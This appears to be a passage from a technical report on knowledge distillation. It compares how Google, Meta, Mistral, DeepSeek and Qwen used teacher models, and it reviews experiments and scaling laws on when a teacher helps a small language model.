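Google has named Gemini models as teachers for several specialised versions of Gemma. The clearest case is TranslateGemma, a set of translation models that Google made from Gemma 3 and released in January 2026. Google's announcement, *TranslateGemma*, describes a process that "distills the 'intuition' of our Gemini models into an open architecture".

The *TranslateGemma Technical Report* (2026) describes how Google's Translate Research Team used Gemini 2.5 Flash to generate translations. For each pair of languages, the team took about a million passages from a public collection of web text and had Gemini translate each one twice, first by always choosing the most likely token and then with some randomness. The team rated both translations with a scoring model and kept the passages where the second most outscored the first, because these were most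 likely to benefit from further attempts. It then had Gemini translate each of these passages 128 times, kept the highest-scoring translations and used Gemini again to remove badly formatted ones.

The team aimed for up to 10,000 examples per language pair. If it kept one translation per passage, it generated about 2 million translations per pair in the first round and 1.28 million in the second, or about 330 for each one kept. TranslateGemma therefore learned from Gemini's best attempts rather than its typical ones. The training data also included human translations, mainly for less common languages, and 30% of the fine-tuning mixture was general instruction data from Gemma 3. After fine-tuning, the team used reinforcement learning with several scoring models, so Gemini's translations were not the only source of improvement.

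In its TranslateGemma announcement, Google credited "our most advanced large models", but the teacher, Gemini 2.5 Flash, was not its flagship. Google had released Gemini 3 Pro at the end of 2025, and Flash was a smaller model even within the 2.5 family. Flash was probably distilled from a larger model itself, since Google trained its smaller Gemini 2.5 models that way. If so, some of what TranslateGemma learned from Flash originally came from a larger Gemini model.

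Google also names the teachers of its embedding models, which turn texts into lists of numbers so that texts with similar meanings have similar lists. Search systems use these lists to find relevant documents. In *EmbeddingGemma* (2025), Google names Gemini Embedding as the teacher. Google had built that model by further training Gemini's weights, according to *Gemini Embedding* (2025).

*EmbeddingGemma 2* (Schechter Vera, Dua and colleagues, 2026) describes the next version in more detail. This model starts from Gemma 4's weights and learns from Gemini Embedding 2. It has 744 million parameters and also handles images, sound and video. For each input, training reduces the squared distance between the student's 768-number vector and a shortened version of the teacher's. The inputs are search queries, correct results and wrong results that look plausible, so the student also learns how the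 teacher tells good results from bad ones. The first training stage, which covers about 300 billion of the 2.9 trillion training tokens, relies almost entirely on this loss. Teacher and student don't need the same tokenizer for this, because each vector represents the whole input.

These releases show that Google is willing to distil Gemini models into open ones and disclose it, which makes it more plausible that Gemma 3 had a Gemini teacher. The evidence is still indirect, because translations and search vectors cover much less of what Gemini can do than training a general-purpose model would.

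### Teachers that were still in training

Meta, Mistral and DeepSeek-AI all name their teachers. But in each case the students learned, at least in part, from an unfinished version.

Meta released two Llama 4 models in April 2025, Maverick and the smaller Scout, which has 109 billion total parameters and 17 billion active. Its announcement credits both to "distillation from Llama 4 Behemoth" and calls Behemoth their teacher, but describes codistillation only for Maverick. Meta may have used codistillation for Scout too, or fine-tuned Scout on text generated by Behemoth, but it doesn't specify the method.

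Because Meta codistilled Maverick during Behemoth's pre-training, Maverick learned from unfinished versions of Behemoth. Meta then fine-tuned Behemoth and trained it with large-scale reinforcement learning, which Meta credits with significant gains in reasoning and coding. Nothing in the announcement indicates that Maverick learned from this later version. Meta's published scores for Behemoth presumably include those gains, so they are for a stronger model than the one that supplied most of Maverick's training targets.

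A year after the announcement, Meta had not published Behemoth's final weights. Even with those weights, outsiders would need the intermediate versions to reproduce Maverick's targets exactly.

Mistral, a French company, gives a much fuller account of its student. It trained Magistral Medium, a reasoning model, by reinforcement learning alone, then used it to teach the 24-billion-parameter Magistral Small. It published only Small's weights. According to *Magistral* (2025), Mistral built the fine-tuning data by first collecting correct solutions that Medium had written during reinforcement learning, leaving out the early ones, whose reasoning was short. It limited the number of solutions per problem so that easy problems would not dominate, and gave extra weight to problems that Medium seldom solved. It then had Medium answer questions from two public collections, OpenThoughts and the code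 part of OpenR1, and filtered the results.

General instruction data made up another 10%. Mistral went through the data four times and chose the version of the student that scored best on AIME 2024, an American mathematics competition. Since Mistral also reports AIME 2024 scores for the finished model, those scores may be slightly inflated. It then trained the student further with reinforcement learning, so the published model isn't purely the result of distillation. Mistral doesn't say how many traces it used or what share came from unfinished versions of Medium.

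DeepSeek-AI documents its training data in the most detail. It fine-tuned six models from other developers on 804,745 examples: four Qwen2.5 models with 1.5, 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters, and two Llama 3 models with 8 and 70 billion. The two smallest Qwen models were already specialised in mathematics, and the larger Llama model was already instruction-tuned. Readers can use the averages in *DeepSeek-R1* to estimate how the training tokens divide between subjects.

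| Subject | Examples | Share of examples | Average tokens | Share of all tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 395,285 | 49% | 6,094 | 56% |
| Code | 211,129 | 26% | 7,436 | 36% |
| Other science and engineering | 10,124 | 1% | 4,929 | 1% |
| Logic | 10,395 | 1% | 2,739 | 1% |
| General | 177,812 | 22% | 1,420 | 6% |

The set contains about 4.3 billion tokens, over 90% of them in mathematics and code. The students had far less opportunity to learn the teacher's writing or general knowledge, which matters when comparing them with the teacher. Most examples contain only one question and one answer, so the students also had little practice with longer conversations.

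To collect the reasoning examples, DeepSeek-AI had the teacher answer each problem several times and kept only correct answers. It checked some answers with fixed rules and had DeepSeek-V3, an earlier open-weight model, judge others against the reference answer. It also removed reasoning that mixed languages or contained long paragraphs or blocks of code. Much of the general data came from DeepSeek-V3's fine-tuning set. For some general tasks, DeepSeek-AI had V3 write out its reasoning before answering. Creating the data took about 5,000 GPU hours, or $10,000 at the rental price the company assumes.

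The reasoning traces in these examples came from an earlier version of R1 that had completed only the first of two main stages of reinforcement learning. DeepSeek-AI then fine-tuned its own large model on the same data it used for the small models, and trained that large model for another 1,700 steps of reinforcement learning to produce R1. A score gap between R1 and a small model therefore includes any gains from that last stage, which the small model could not have learned from these examples. R1 is still a better stand-in for the real teacher than anything available for Llama 4 or Magistral, because anyone can run it.

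### Identifying a teacher from its student

If a developer doesn't name the teacher, an outsider can look for traces of it in the student's answers. The simplest test is to ask the student which developer made it. But Google also applied Gemma 2's self-identification filter to Gemma 3 and 4, so a correct answer from Gemma doesn't rule out any teacher. A wrong answer is weak evidence too, because a model can learn the name of a well-known chatbot from web pages.

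Writing style is harder to filter out, especially after on-policy distillation, which Fang and colleagues found pushes the student to sound like its teacher. An outsider could compare the student's common phrases and sentence patterns with those of several possible teachers. But chatbots from different companies often write alike, partly because they learn from similar data, which makes the teacher hard to identify.

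Open weights make a more precise test possible, because anyone can compute the probability that the student gives to any text. Suppose a candidate teacher $A$ writes a set of answers $y$ with $N$ tokens in total. Write $P_1$ for the student's probabilities after post-training and $P_0$ for those of the same model before it. The quantity

$$g(A) = \frac{1}{N}\big[\log P_1(y) - \log P_0(y)\big]$$

measures how much more likely post-training made $A$'s answers. Google publishes both versions of Gemma 3, so an outsider could compute this for each candidate. If the average log-probability per token rose from −1.2 to −0.8 on one candidate's answers and from −1.1 to −0.9 on another's, the gains would be 0.4 and 0.2, and the first would be the better suspect. The comparison between candidates is essential, because almost any post-training makes chatbot-like answers more likely.

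This test can't identify a teacher that Google used in pre-training, because that teacher would have influenced both versions. It can only rank models that outsiders can access, so if the real teacher is an internal model, its closest public relative will probably rank first. It also can't separate direct from indirect teaching, since a student of Gemini 2.5 Flash might also resemble whichever model taught Flash. A high score for a Gemini model would be further evidence that Gemma learned from something in that family, but it wouldn't establish which one.

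### The documented teachers compared

The table separates what developers state from what outsiders have to infer, and adds Muse Glimmer for comparison.

| Student | Teacher | Teacher's status | Signal | Documentation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B and 9B, pre-training | Probably Gemma 2 27B | Public, if so | Full probabilities | Method stated, teacher implied |
| Gemma 2, post-training | Unnamed larger model | Probably withheld | Text, and scoring of the student's own text | Method stated, teacher unnamed |
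| Gemma 3 | Unnamed; probably a Gemini model | Almost certainly withheld | 256 sampled probabilities per token; post-training signal unspecified | Method partly stated, teacher unnamed |
| Gemma 4 | Undisclosed | Unknown | Undisclosed | Distillation only assumed |
| TranslateGemma | Gemini 2.5 Flash | Withheld, access sold | Filtered translations | Strong |
| EmbeddingGemma 1 and 2 | Gemini Embedding 1 and 2 | Withheld | Vectors | Strong |
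| Llama 4 Maverick | Behemoth, during its training | Unreleased as of spring 2026 | Probabilities mixed with hard targets | Teacher named, loss not published |
| Llama 4 Scout | Behemoth | Unreleased as of spring 2026 | Undisclosed | Teacher named, no method |
| Muse Glimmer | Muse Spark, version unspecified | Withheld at first; one version public since October 2026 | Probabilities | Teacher named, few details |
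| Magistral Small | Magistral Medium, partly during its training | Withheld | Reasoning traces | Strong, but no number of traces |
| DeepSeek-R1's six students | An intermediate version of R1, and DeepSeek-V3 | Final R1 and V3 public | Reasoning traces and other text | Strongest |

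## Experiments that train the same model with and without a teacher

Comparing published models is a poor way to judge what a teacher contributed. Hariri, Chen and colleagues note in *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning LLMs* (2026) that two such models can differ at once in training signal, computing budget and how testers ran them. A few developers and academic groups have instead trained the same starting model with and without a teacher, though most of their comparisons also change something else.

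### Pre-training on a teacher's probabilities

Google published the best-known pre-training comparison in *Gemma 2*. It trained one 2B model from scratch and distilled another from a 7B teacher, using 500 billion tokens for each. Averaged over three benchmarks, the model trained from scratch scored 60.3 and the distilled one 67.7. Google did not name the benchmarks or give the teacher's score, so outsiders can't calculate how much distillation narrowed the gap between the 2B model and its teacher.

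The team also measured perplexity, the exponential of the average loss per token. A model with a perplexity of 20 is as uncertain, on average, as if it were choosing evenly among 20 tokens. All three students had the same 7B teacher.

| Student | Perplexity from scratch | Perplexity when distilled | Reduction in loss | Range allowed by rounding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200M | 23 | 21 | 0.09 nats | 0.05 to 0.14 |
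| 400M | 19 | 17 | 0.11 nats | 0.06 to 0.17 |
| 1B | 17 | 15 | 0.13 nats | 0.06 to 0.19 |

The Gemma Team concluded that the gain persists as the student grows. That seems right, but the gain's apparent increase from 0.09 to 0.13 nats could be due to rounding.

The paper also compares the released Gemma 2 2B with the first Gemma 2B, but this comparison is much weaker because Google also changed the architecture between the two generations, so it doesn't isolate the teacher's effect. Gemma 2 2B averaged 48.7 across the benchmarks, against 44.2 for the earlier model, despite training on 2 trillion tokens instead of 3 trillion. The team took this 4.5-point gain as confirmation that distillation works.

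These results are from 2024, and later experiments mostly found smaller gains. In *Strong Teacher Not Needed?*, Lu and Liu (2026) trained a 1.7B model on 50 billion tokens of educational web text, once without a teacher and once with each of 24 teachers. They kept the data order and random seed the same, so the teacher's signal was the only difference. The best teachers lowered perplexity by 4.3% on unseen text from the same collection and by 8.9% on other kinds of text. They raised average accuracy on 15 benchmarks by 4.3%, or less than 2 percentage points, from a baseline of 40.1%. These figures slightly overstate the gains, because Lu and Liu tried six mixtures of soft and hard targets and reported the best one for each type of test.

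Other measured gains are similar or smaller. Lu and Liu's best perplexity results are equivalent to gains of about 0.04 nats on text from the same collection and 0.09 nats on other kinds of text. The students that Anshumann and colleagues trained with full distributions gained 0.06 nats over those without a teacher. *Perturbing Inputs Improves Pretraining Distillation* (2026) describes a method that lowers a 135M model's loss by 0.025 nats more than ordinary distillation does. The paper reports this extra reduction as 1.45 times the gain from ordinary distillation, which was therefore only about 0.017 nats. These losses come from different texts and tokenizers, so the comparison is rough. Gemma 2's gain may be larger partly because its 7B teacher was probably trained on far more than the 300 billion tokens that Lu and Liu used for their best-trained teachers.

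Lu and Liu's results also suggest how much extra text a teacher can replace. To obtain their teachers, they trained other 1.7B models for longer without distillation. After 80 billion tokens, one of these had a perplexity of 11.5 and an accuracy of 41.9%. The best distilled students reached a perplexity of about 11.7 and an accuracy of about 41.8% after 50 billion tokens. In this setup, the best teacher therefore replaced roughly 30 billion tokens of ordinary text. A developer could have trained on more text instead of using a teacher, unless it had run out of good text. Google gave much the same reason for distilling Gemma 2.

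Some of the gain doesn't require a teacher more capable than the student. When Lu and Liu used a teacher of the same size, trained on the same number of tokens, the student still improved by 1.0% and 3.5% on the two perplexity measures and by 1.5% on accuracy. These gains are between about a quarter and two-fifths of the best ones. The teacher was trained on partly different text from the same collection, which may have helped. Soft targets are also less noisy than hard ones, whatever the teacher's ability. The improvement over a baseline trained without a teacher therefore overstates how much of the teacher's superior ability the student acquired.

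*Two mathematical models of knowledge distillation* (2026) supports the explanation based on noise. The experiment trained OpenAI's GPT-2 small with and without GPT-2 medium as its teacher, on several sets of text that varied in how predictable the next token was. The distilled student reached a given loss in fewer steps on every set, and the reduction was largest on the least predictable text. A single hard target is least informative on such text, so averaging over the alternatives helps most. The experiment used the learning rate that worked best for the baseline, so the comparison may understate the benefit of distillation.

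Meta published no such comparison for Llama 4. Without a version of Maverick trained on the same data but with no teacher, outsiders can't separate Behemoth's contribution from the effects of the rest of the training recipe. *Muse Glimmer 30B* (2026), by Meta's Muse Glimmer team, gives more detail and compares the model's dense design with two mixture-of-experts designs under the same memory limit, but it reports no pre-training run without Muse Spark. For post-training, it reports that adding on-policy distillation before reinforcement learning "consistently improves" the outcome, but gives no figures.

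### Reasoning traces against reinforcement learning in DeepSeek-R1

For reasoning models, the main alternative to a teacher is to train the small model by reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers. DeepSeek-AI tested both approaches on Qwen2.5-32B and published the results in the supplement to *DeepSeek-R1*. DeepSeek-AI trained one copy by reinforcement learning alone, for more than 10,000 steps, on mathematics, code and science. Each step used 32 questions with 16 answers to each, so the model generated over 5 million answers. DeepSeek-AI fine-tuned the other copy on the roughly 800,000 examples it used for all its distilled models, with no reinforcement learning.

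| Test | Reinforcement learning alone | Distilled | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024, average attempt | 47.0 | 72.6 | +25.6 |
| AIME 2024, majority vote of 64 attempts | 60.0 | 83.3 | +23.3 |
| MATH-500 | 91.6 | 94.3 | +2.7 |
| GPQA Diamond | 55.0 | 62.1 | +7.1 |
| LiveCodeBench | 40.2 | 57.2 | +17.0 |

MATH-500 is a set of 500 mathematics problems, GPQA Diamond contains doctoral-level science questions, and LiveCodeBench contains programming contest problems. AIME has only 30 problems a year, so each is worth 3.3 points, but a lead of 25.6 points is far too large to come from one or two lucky answers.

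DeepSeek-AI concluded that distilling a stronger model into a small one gives excellent results, whereas a small model trained with the paper's reinforcement learning would need enormous computing power and might still do worse. It added that going beyond existing abilities may require larger base models and more reinforcement learning, because distillation needs a stronger model to learn from.

The claim about cost depends on already having the teacher. The fine-tuning data took only 5,000 GPU hours to create, but DeepSeek-AI used 101,000 to train R1-Zero, its first large model trained purely by reinforcement learning, and 41,000 to train R1. That training cost doesn't matter to someone who downloads R1, and a company that distils many students can spread it across them. But a company that wanted only one 32B model might not save anything by training a 671B model first. The cost table doesn't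 include the 32B reinforcement learning run, so readers can't compare the two costs exactly.

The two copies also differed in more than whether they had a teacher, since they trained on different questions and only the distilled one saw worked solutions. A stricter control would be a third copy fine-tuned on the distilled copy's questions, with solutions from another source, such as people. DeepSeek-AI states that distilled models consistently beat models trained on human-written data, but its tables of distilled models include no such baseline.

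The copy trained without a teacher may also have learned indirectly from other models. DeepSeek-AI found many answers by OpenAI models on the web pages it used to pre-train DeepSeek-V3, and Qwen's developers could easily have collected similar pages. DeepSeek-AI therefore repeated the reinforcement learning on Qwen2-Math-7B, which came out in August 2024, a month before OpenAI's first reasoning model. The trained model scored 22.3% on AIME 2024 and 18.1% on AIME 2025, compared with 7.9% and 4.6% for the ordinary instruction-tuned version. So reinforcement learning can produce a large improvement even in a small model that was probably never trained on another model's long reasoning traces. The experiment did not include a distilled version for comparison.

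### The three versions of Magistral Small

*Magistral* reports the cleanest public test that involves a withheld teacher. Mistral trained the same 24B model, Mistral Small 3, in three ways: on traces from Magistral Medium, by reinforcement learning alone, and on the traces and then by reinforcement learning.

| Test | Traces alone | Reinforcement learning alone | Both (published model) | Gain from adding traces to reinforcement learning |
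|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 65.4 | 65.8 | 70.7 | +4.9 |
| AIME 2025 | 55.6 | 51.9 | 62.8 | +10.9 |
| MATH-500 | 93.2 | 95.4 | 95.9 | +0.5 |
| GPQA | 63.4 | 68.8 | 68.2 | −0.6 |
| LiveCodeBench v5 | 52.2 | 46.4 | 55.8 | +9.4 |
| LiveCodeBench v6 | 44.6 | 42.4 | 47.4 | +5.0 |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 5.3 | 6.1 | 6.4 | +0.3 |
| Average | 54.2 | 53.8 | 58.2 | +4.3 |

The last column is the most useful for judging what the withheld teacher contributed to the public model, because without Medium's traces Mistral could still have released the version trained by reinforcement learning alone. Compared with that version, the traces added about 4 points on average. Nearly all of the gain came from AIME and programming, with almost none on MATH-500, GPQA or Humanity's Last Exam, a very hard test across many subjects. The published model scored slightly lower on GPQA than the version trained without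 a teacher.

Comparing the model only before and after training on the traces would give a much higher estimate of the teacher's contribution. In a related experiment, a 24B starting checkpoint scored 32.2 on AIME 2024 before any reasoning training. If the main experiment started from a similar checkpoint, training on the traces doubled the model's score. The higher and lower estimates can both be right, because the model could have learned most of the same things from either the traces or reinforcement learning.

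Some of the 4-point difference in Mistral's test may come from more varied questions, because the fine-tuning data also drew on public question collections. Mistral also appears to have trained each version only once, and scores can easily differ by a point or two between runs.

### Why Mistral and DeepSeek disagree

Mistral presents its results as contradicting DeepSeek's finding that small models do better with distillation than with reinforcement learning alone. On AIME 2024, DeepSeek's distilled model beat its model trained only by reinforcement learning by 25.6 points (72.6 to 47.0), while Mistral's distilled model trailed by 0.4 (65.4 to 65.8). The two companies' distilled models differed by only 7.2 points and their models trained only by reinforcement learning by 18.8, so about 70% of the disagreement comes from how well reinforcement learning worked.

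Mistral had several months to learn from DeepSeek's method, and changed it in ways that could explain this. DeepSeek-AI had kept a small penalty for drifting from the starting model, and Mistral removed it. Mistral also let unlikely but useful reasoning steps gain probability faster, and discarded groups of answers that were all correct or all wrong, since the model can't learn from them which answers are better.

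Mistral also filtered its mathematics problems by difficulty, reducing about 699,000 to 38,000 that were neither too easy nor too hard. For the first round of filtering, an older and larger model, Mistral Large 2, attempted each problem 16 times. For the second, Mistral used a 24B model that it had already trained by reinforcement learning. The run without a teacher therefore had some help from a larger model, although no text from Mistral Large 2 entered the training.

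The starting models may also matter. In early experiments, DeepSeek-AI found that a 7B dense model and a 16B mixture-of-experts model didn't improve on AIME through reinforcement learning, and fell into repetition as their answers grew longer. Reinforcement learning did work on the mathematics-specialised Qwen2-Math-7B, which suggests that size isn't the only requirement. The method can only reward correct answers that the model sometimes writes, so a weak starting model may get too little reward to learn from, whereas a teacher's traces supply correct answers from the start.

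DeepSeek probably gained the remaining 7 points from a stronger teacher, a larger base model and different data. The two companies also tested their models with slightly different settings.

DeepSeek-AI's and Mistral's conclusions are mostly compatible. DeepSeek-AI limited its claim to the reinforcement learning in its own paper, and Mistral used a better version. DeepSeek-AI had also written that adding reinforcement learning after distillation could "substantially boost" its students, and Mistral later found this too. Mistral compared scores but not compute, so its results don't challenge the claim that distillation needs less compute. They do contradict the general rule that a small model can't match distillation through reinforcement learning alone. That rule was widespread at the time. *Reinforcement Learning Teachers of Test Time Scaling* (2025), which came out in the same month as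 Magistral, describes distillation as both cheaper and notably more effective for small models.

### Qwen3's comparison of scores and GPU hours

The *Qwen3 Technical Report* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2025) compares the scores and compute use of reinforcement learning and on-policy distillation from a larger Qwen3 model. Both runs started from the same 8B model, which had already been fine-tuned on text from larger Qwen3 models, and continued its training on mathematics and code.

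| | Starting model | After reinforcement learning | After on-policy distillation |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 55.0 | 67.6 | 74.4 |
| AIME 2025 | 42.8 | 55.5 | 65.5 |
| MATH-500 | 92.4 | 94.8 | 97.0 |
| LiveCodeBench v5 | 42.0 | 52.9 | 60.3 |
| GPQA Diamond | 55.6 | 61.3 | 63.3 |
| GPU hours for this stage | – | 17,920 | 1,800 |

On-policy distillation did better than reinforcement learning on every test and used a tenth of the GPU hours. This fits the theory, since the student gets feedback from the teacher on every token, whereas reinforcement learning scores only the whole answer.

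Both versions in this comparison had a teacher at some point, because the starting model was itself a distilled student. The comparison therefore measures only what a teacher adds in the second stage of training. The GPU hours exclude training the teacher, and the report doesn't specify whether they include running it. It is also unclear whether the Qwen team put as much effort into the reinforcement learning as Mistral did. Even so, a tenfold difference could shrink considerably and still be large, so this is strong evidence that distillation takes less compute for a company that already has a flagship.

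DeepSeek-AI and Mistral fine-tuned their students on traces the teacher had already completed, and Mistral's student did no better than one trained by reinforcement learning. The Qwen result suggests that a teacher may help more when it responds to the student's own attempts. That would give the developer of a withheld teacher an advantage over outsiders who can buy only its text.

### Whether a teacher adds abilities or sharpens existing ones

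Average scores do not distinguish between a model that has learned to solve new kinds of problem and one that now reliably solves problems it used to solve occasionally. Researchers try to separate the two with pass@k, the chance that at least one of $k$ attempts at a problem is correct. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability $p$, then

$$\text{pass@}k = 1 - (1-p)^k.$$

Suppose a model has a 5% chance of solving each of ten problems on each attempt. Its pass@1 is 5%, and its pass@64 is about 96%. After training, it solves nine of the problems 60% of the time and never solves the tenth, so its pass@1 rises to 54% and its pass@64 falls to 90%. The model is now far more useful to someone who asks once, but it can solve fewer problems. Researchers often call this improvement sharpening.

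*Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2025) argued that reinforcement learning only makes a model more likely to find solutions it could already reach. It compared versions of Qwen2.5-Math-7B with up to 256 attempts per problem. The version trained by reinforcement learning did not go beyond what the base model could solve given enough attempts, but a version distilled from a stronger reasoning model did. The paper attributed this to new reasoning patterns introduced by the teacher.

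If this is right, a developer who publishes a student distilled from a withheld teacher could be releasing abilities that nobody could easily have drawn out of the public base model by practice alone. But the comparison used finished models trained on different data, so the distilled model may have benefited from more problems and more training. It is also hard to tell a new ability from a very rare one using pass@256. If a model solves a problem once in 1,000 attempts on average, 256 attempts will include a success only about 23% of the time.

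The Qwen team found the same pattern in its own comparison. Reinforcement learning left the 8B model's pass@64 unchanged, at 90.0% on AIME 2024 and 83.3% on AIME 2025, while on-policy distillation raised it to 93.3% and 86.7%. The team concluded that a teacher expands what the student can explore. But each year's test has 30 problems, so each increase is one more problem solved.

*Reinforcement-aware Knowledge Distillation for LLM Reasoning* (2026) reports a related comparison of two ways to combine a teacher with reinforcement learning. Training the student to match the teacher's probabilities directly mainly raised pass@32, while a method that imitated the teacher more selectively and prioritised the reward mainly raised pass@1. This suggests that imitation broadens the range of solutions a student tries, while training on reward concentrates its attempts on solutions that work. Mistral's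 majority-vote results on AIME 2024 are at least consistent with this. Adding reinforcement learning to training on the traces raised the average score per attempt from 65.4 to 70.7 but lowered the majority-vote score from 90.0 to 83.3, a difference of two problems.

Distillation does not always add abilities. *Reinforcement Learning vs. Distillation* (Kim, Shrestha et al., 2025) separated the reasoning patterns in a teacher's text from the knowledge in it. Learning the patterns reliably raised the student's accuracy, but the student became able to solve more problems only when the text also contained knowledge the student lacked. With patterns alone, it improved on easier questions and got worse on the hardest ones, as models did under reinforcement learning. The paper also found that reinforcement learning led small models to write good answers that had not appeared in their output before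 training, so "sharpening" does not fully describe that method.

*Why Distillation can Outperform Zero-RL* (2025) gives indirect evidence that patterns matter. Distillation from a small number of examples beat reinforcement learning from the same base model. The distilled model tried more approaches to a problem, kept better track of its own reasoning, and used many more logical connectors. A few examples can't contain much mathematics, so the base model must already have had most of the knowledge it needed. In such cases the teacher contributes a way of working, which a public teacher or a better reinforcement learning method could probably supply too. But practice with right-or-wrong scores has no direct way of providing facts and techniques that the base model never learned.

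Researchers still disagree about the limits of reinforcement learning. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) cites studies on both sides and argues that a model can exceed its base model's abilities without a teacher's traces. The method uses many attempts to find the limit of what a model can solve and selects training problems accordingly. The paper attributes some earlier failures to correct solutions being too rare to influence training. If so, the gap between distillation and reinforcement learning in the 2025 experiments is partly due to how developers chose their problems, as the gap between DeepSeek's and Mistral's results also seems to be.

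## Experiments on how strong the teacher is and how small the student is

If a small model keeps improving as its teacher gets stronger, a student of a withheld flagship may have abilities that outsiders could not have given it. But if a mid-sized teacher works just as well, outsiders could train a similar student with a public teacher.

### The capacity gap

Researchers speak of a capacity gap when a much stronger teacher produces a worse student. In 2020, Mirzadeh and colleagues found that a small image classifier sometimes learned less from a very large teacher than from a medium-sized one. They addressed this with a "teacher assistant", a medium-sized network that learned from the large teacher and then taught the small one.

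*Distillation Scaling Laws* (Busbridge, Shidani and colleagues, 2025) gives a simple mathematical model in which a better teacher produces a worse student. Suppose the right answer has four equally important components, each of size 1, and the squares of the values a model learns can add up to at most 1. A teacher that can represent only the first component learns it fully, which leaves a squared error of 3. A teacher that can represent all four learns a value of 0.5 for each, since four times 0.5² is 1, and its squared error is only 1. But a student that can represent only the first component copies a value of 1 from the weaker teacher and 0.5 from the stronger one, because the stronger teacher uses part of its limited capacity on components the student can't learn.

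Real language models have no such simple budget, so this shows only that the effect is possible. In the same researchers' experiments with language models, the KL divergence between teacher and student grew as the teacher improved. Once the teacher improved past a certain point, the student's own predictions also got worse.

### Gemma 3's test with two teachers

The Gemma Team suspected that earlier studies had favoured small teachers because they trained their students too briefly. The team trained a student with a small teacher and with a large one, for various numbers of tokens. The *Gemma 3 Technical Report* states that the small teacher was better in short training runs and the large one in long runs.

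The team's explanation is that a worse teacher has a regularising effect, which can outweigh the benefit of a better teacher's predictions in a short training run. With enough training, the better predictions matter more.

The published figure shows only the relative difference in perplexity between the two students. Google did not give the sizes of the teachers or the student, so the "large" teacher could have been anything from a mid-sized model to a flagship. The figure also includes no student trained without a teacher, so it is unclear how the difference between the teachers compares with the benefit of having one at all.

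Lu and Liu found that, at high token budgets, teachers of the student's own size beat larger ones. Among the large teachers, those trained on fewer tokens beat those trained on more. These results may well be compatible with Google's, which look like the opposite, because Lu and Liu used far fewer tokens per parameter. Their 1.7B student trained on only 50 billion tokens, or about 29 per parameter, while Google used about 520 per parameter for Gemma 3 27B and 2,000 for the 1B model.

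### A scaling law for distillation

A scaling law is a formula, fitted to many training runs, that predicts a model's loss from its size and training data. Busbridge and colleagues, most of them at Apple, trained models with 143 million to 12.6 billion parameters on up to 512 billion tokens. For ordinary training without a teacher, their fit is

$$\tilde L_S = 1.22 + \left(\frac{3355}{N_S^{0.408}} + \frac{18186}{D_S^{0.431}}\right)^{0.452},$$

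where $N_S$ is the number of parameters, not counting those that store the vocabulary, and $D_S$ is the number of training tokens. For a distilled student, they fitted 697 runs with

$$L_S = L_T + M\,\big(A N_S^{-\alpha} + B D_S^{-\beta}\big)^{\gamma}, \qquad M = L_T^{-c_0}\Big[1 + \big(L_T / (d_1 \tilde L_S)\big)^{1/f_1}\Big]^{-c_1 f_1}.$$

Here $L_S$ is the student's loss on ordinary text, $L_T$ is the teacher's, and $\tilde L_S$ is the loss the same student would have reached on the same number of tokens without a teacher. The other letters are constants.[^const] The term added to $L_T$ is the amount by which the student's loss exceeds the teacher's, and the factor $M$ makes this gap depend on how good the teacher is.

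A better teacher lowers $L_T$ but increases the shortfall. Beyond some point the shortfall grows faster than the teacher improves, which is called the capacity gap. A larger $N_S$ reduces the shortfall directly. More tokens reduce it mainly through $\tilde L_S$, because the term containing $D_S$ is tiny with the published constants. Busbridge and colleagues found that the teacher's size and training data affect the student's loss only through $L_T$, so a small teacher trained for a long time can replace a large one trained briefly.

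The table below applies both formulas to a student the size of Gemma 3 4B, which has 3.2 billion parameters excluding its vocabulary and image encoder. Under the ordinary scaling law, teacher losses of 2.00, 1.85 and 1.70 correspond to models with about 2, 7 and 40 billion parameters, each trained on 14 trillion tokens.

| Teacher | Student's loss after 250 billion tokens | After 1 trillion | After 4 trillion |
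|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2.053 | 1.994 | 1.959 |
| Loss 2.00 (about 2B) | 2.056 | 2.030 | 2.019 |
| Loss 1.85 (about 7B) | 2.025 | 1.984 | 1.959 |
| Loss 1.70 (about 40B) | 2.033 | 1.999 | 1.976 |

The 7B teacher is the best of the three at every budget, and the 40B teacher is worse because of the capacity gap. The 7B teacher's advantage over ordinary training shrinks from 0.028 nats to 0.010 and then to nothing at 4 trillion tokens, the number Google used for Gemma 3 4B. The paper's general finding is that ordinary training always catches up if the student gets enough tokens, and an unsuitable teacher then holds the student back. Larger students need more tokens to reach that point.

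The exact figures are not very reliable. The formulas have prediction errors of up to about 1%, or 0.02 nats, which is as large as many of the differences in the table. Two of the columns and the two stronger teachers are also outside the range tested in the experiments. Google did distil Gemma 3 4B on 4 trillion tokens, so presumably it expected some benefit. The law also covers only how well a model predicts English web text. The models in the study scored close to chance on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, and on MMLU, a broad knowledge test, so the law can't show how a stronger teacher affects reasoning.

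Busbridge and colleagues report only that the best teacher's loss falls slightly as the student's training grows from 250 billion to 16 trillion tokens. Their law also doesn't contain a clear reversal like the one in Google's test. Google's result is more relevant to its own models, but Google gives no numbers for it.

### Who pays for the teacher

Whether distillation saves compute depends on which costs the developer counts. Write $F(N)$ for the number of operations a model with $N$ parameters needs to process one token, and $N_T$ and $D_T$ for the teacher's parameters and training tokens. The full cost is approximately

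$$C \approx 3F(N_S)D_S + F(N_T)D_S + 3F(N_T)D_T.$$

The terms are the compute used to train the student, to run the teacher on the student's text, and to train the teacher. If the teacher already exists, the last term disappears. If the developer has also stored the teacher's probabilities, or can spread the compute for producing them over many students, the second term disappears too.

When the compute for training the teacher isn't counted, distillation can greatly reduce the tokens and compute a student needs. In the paper's example, a 500M-parameter student that must reach a loss of 2.4 would need about 39 billion tokens without a teacher, according to the ordinary scaling law. With distillation, it needs about 26 billion tokens and three-quarters of the compute. A 10B student that must reach 2.2 would need about 19 billion tokens without a teacher, and distillation halves both the tokens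 and the compute. The paper labels this example as including the compute for training the teacher, but that is probably a mistake, since the same analysis finds that distillation never saves compute when the teacher's training is counted.

A developer that wants just one student and has no teacher is therefore better off training the student directly. If it did train a teacher, the most efficient teacher at large budgets would be only slightly larger than the student, so it would make little sense to build a flagship just to teach one small model. But a company that built its flagship to sell answers has already paid for it, so distillation can be worthwhile.

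### Choosing a teacher for reasoning traces

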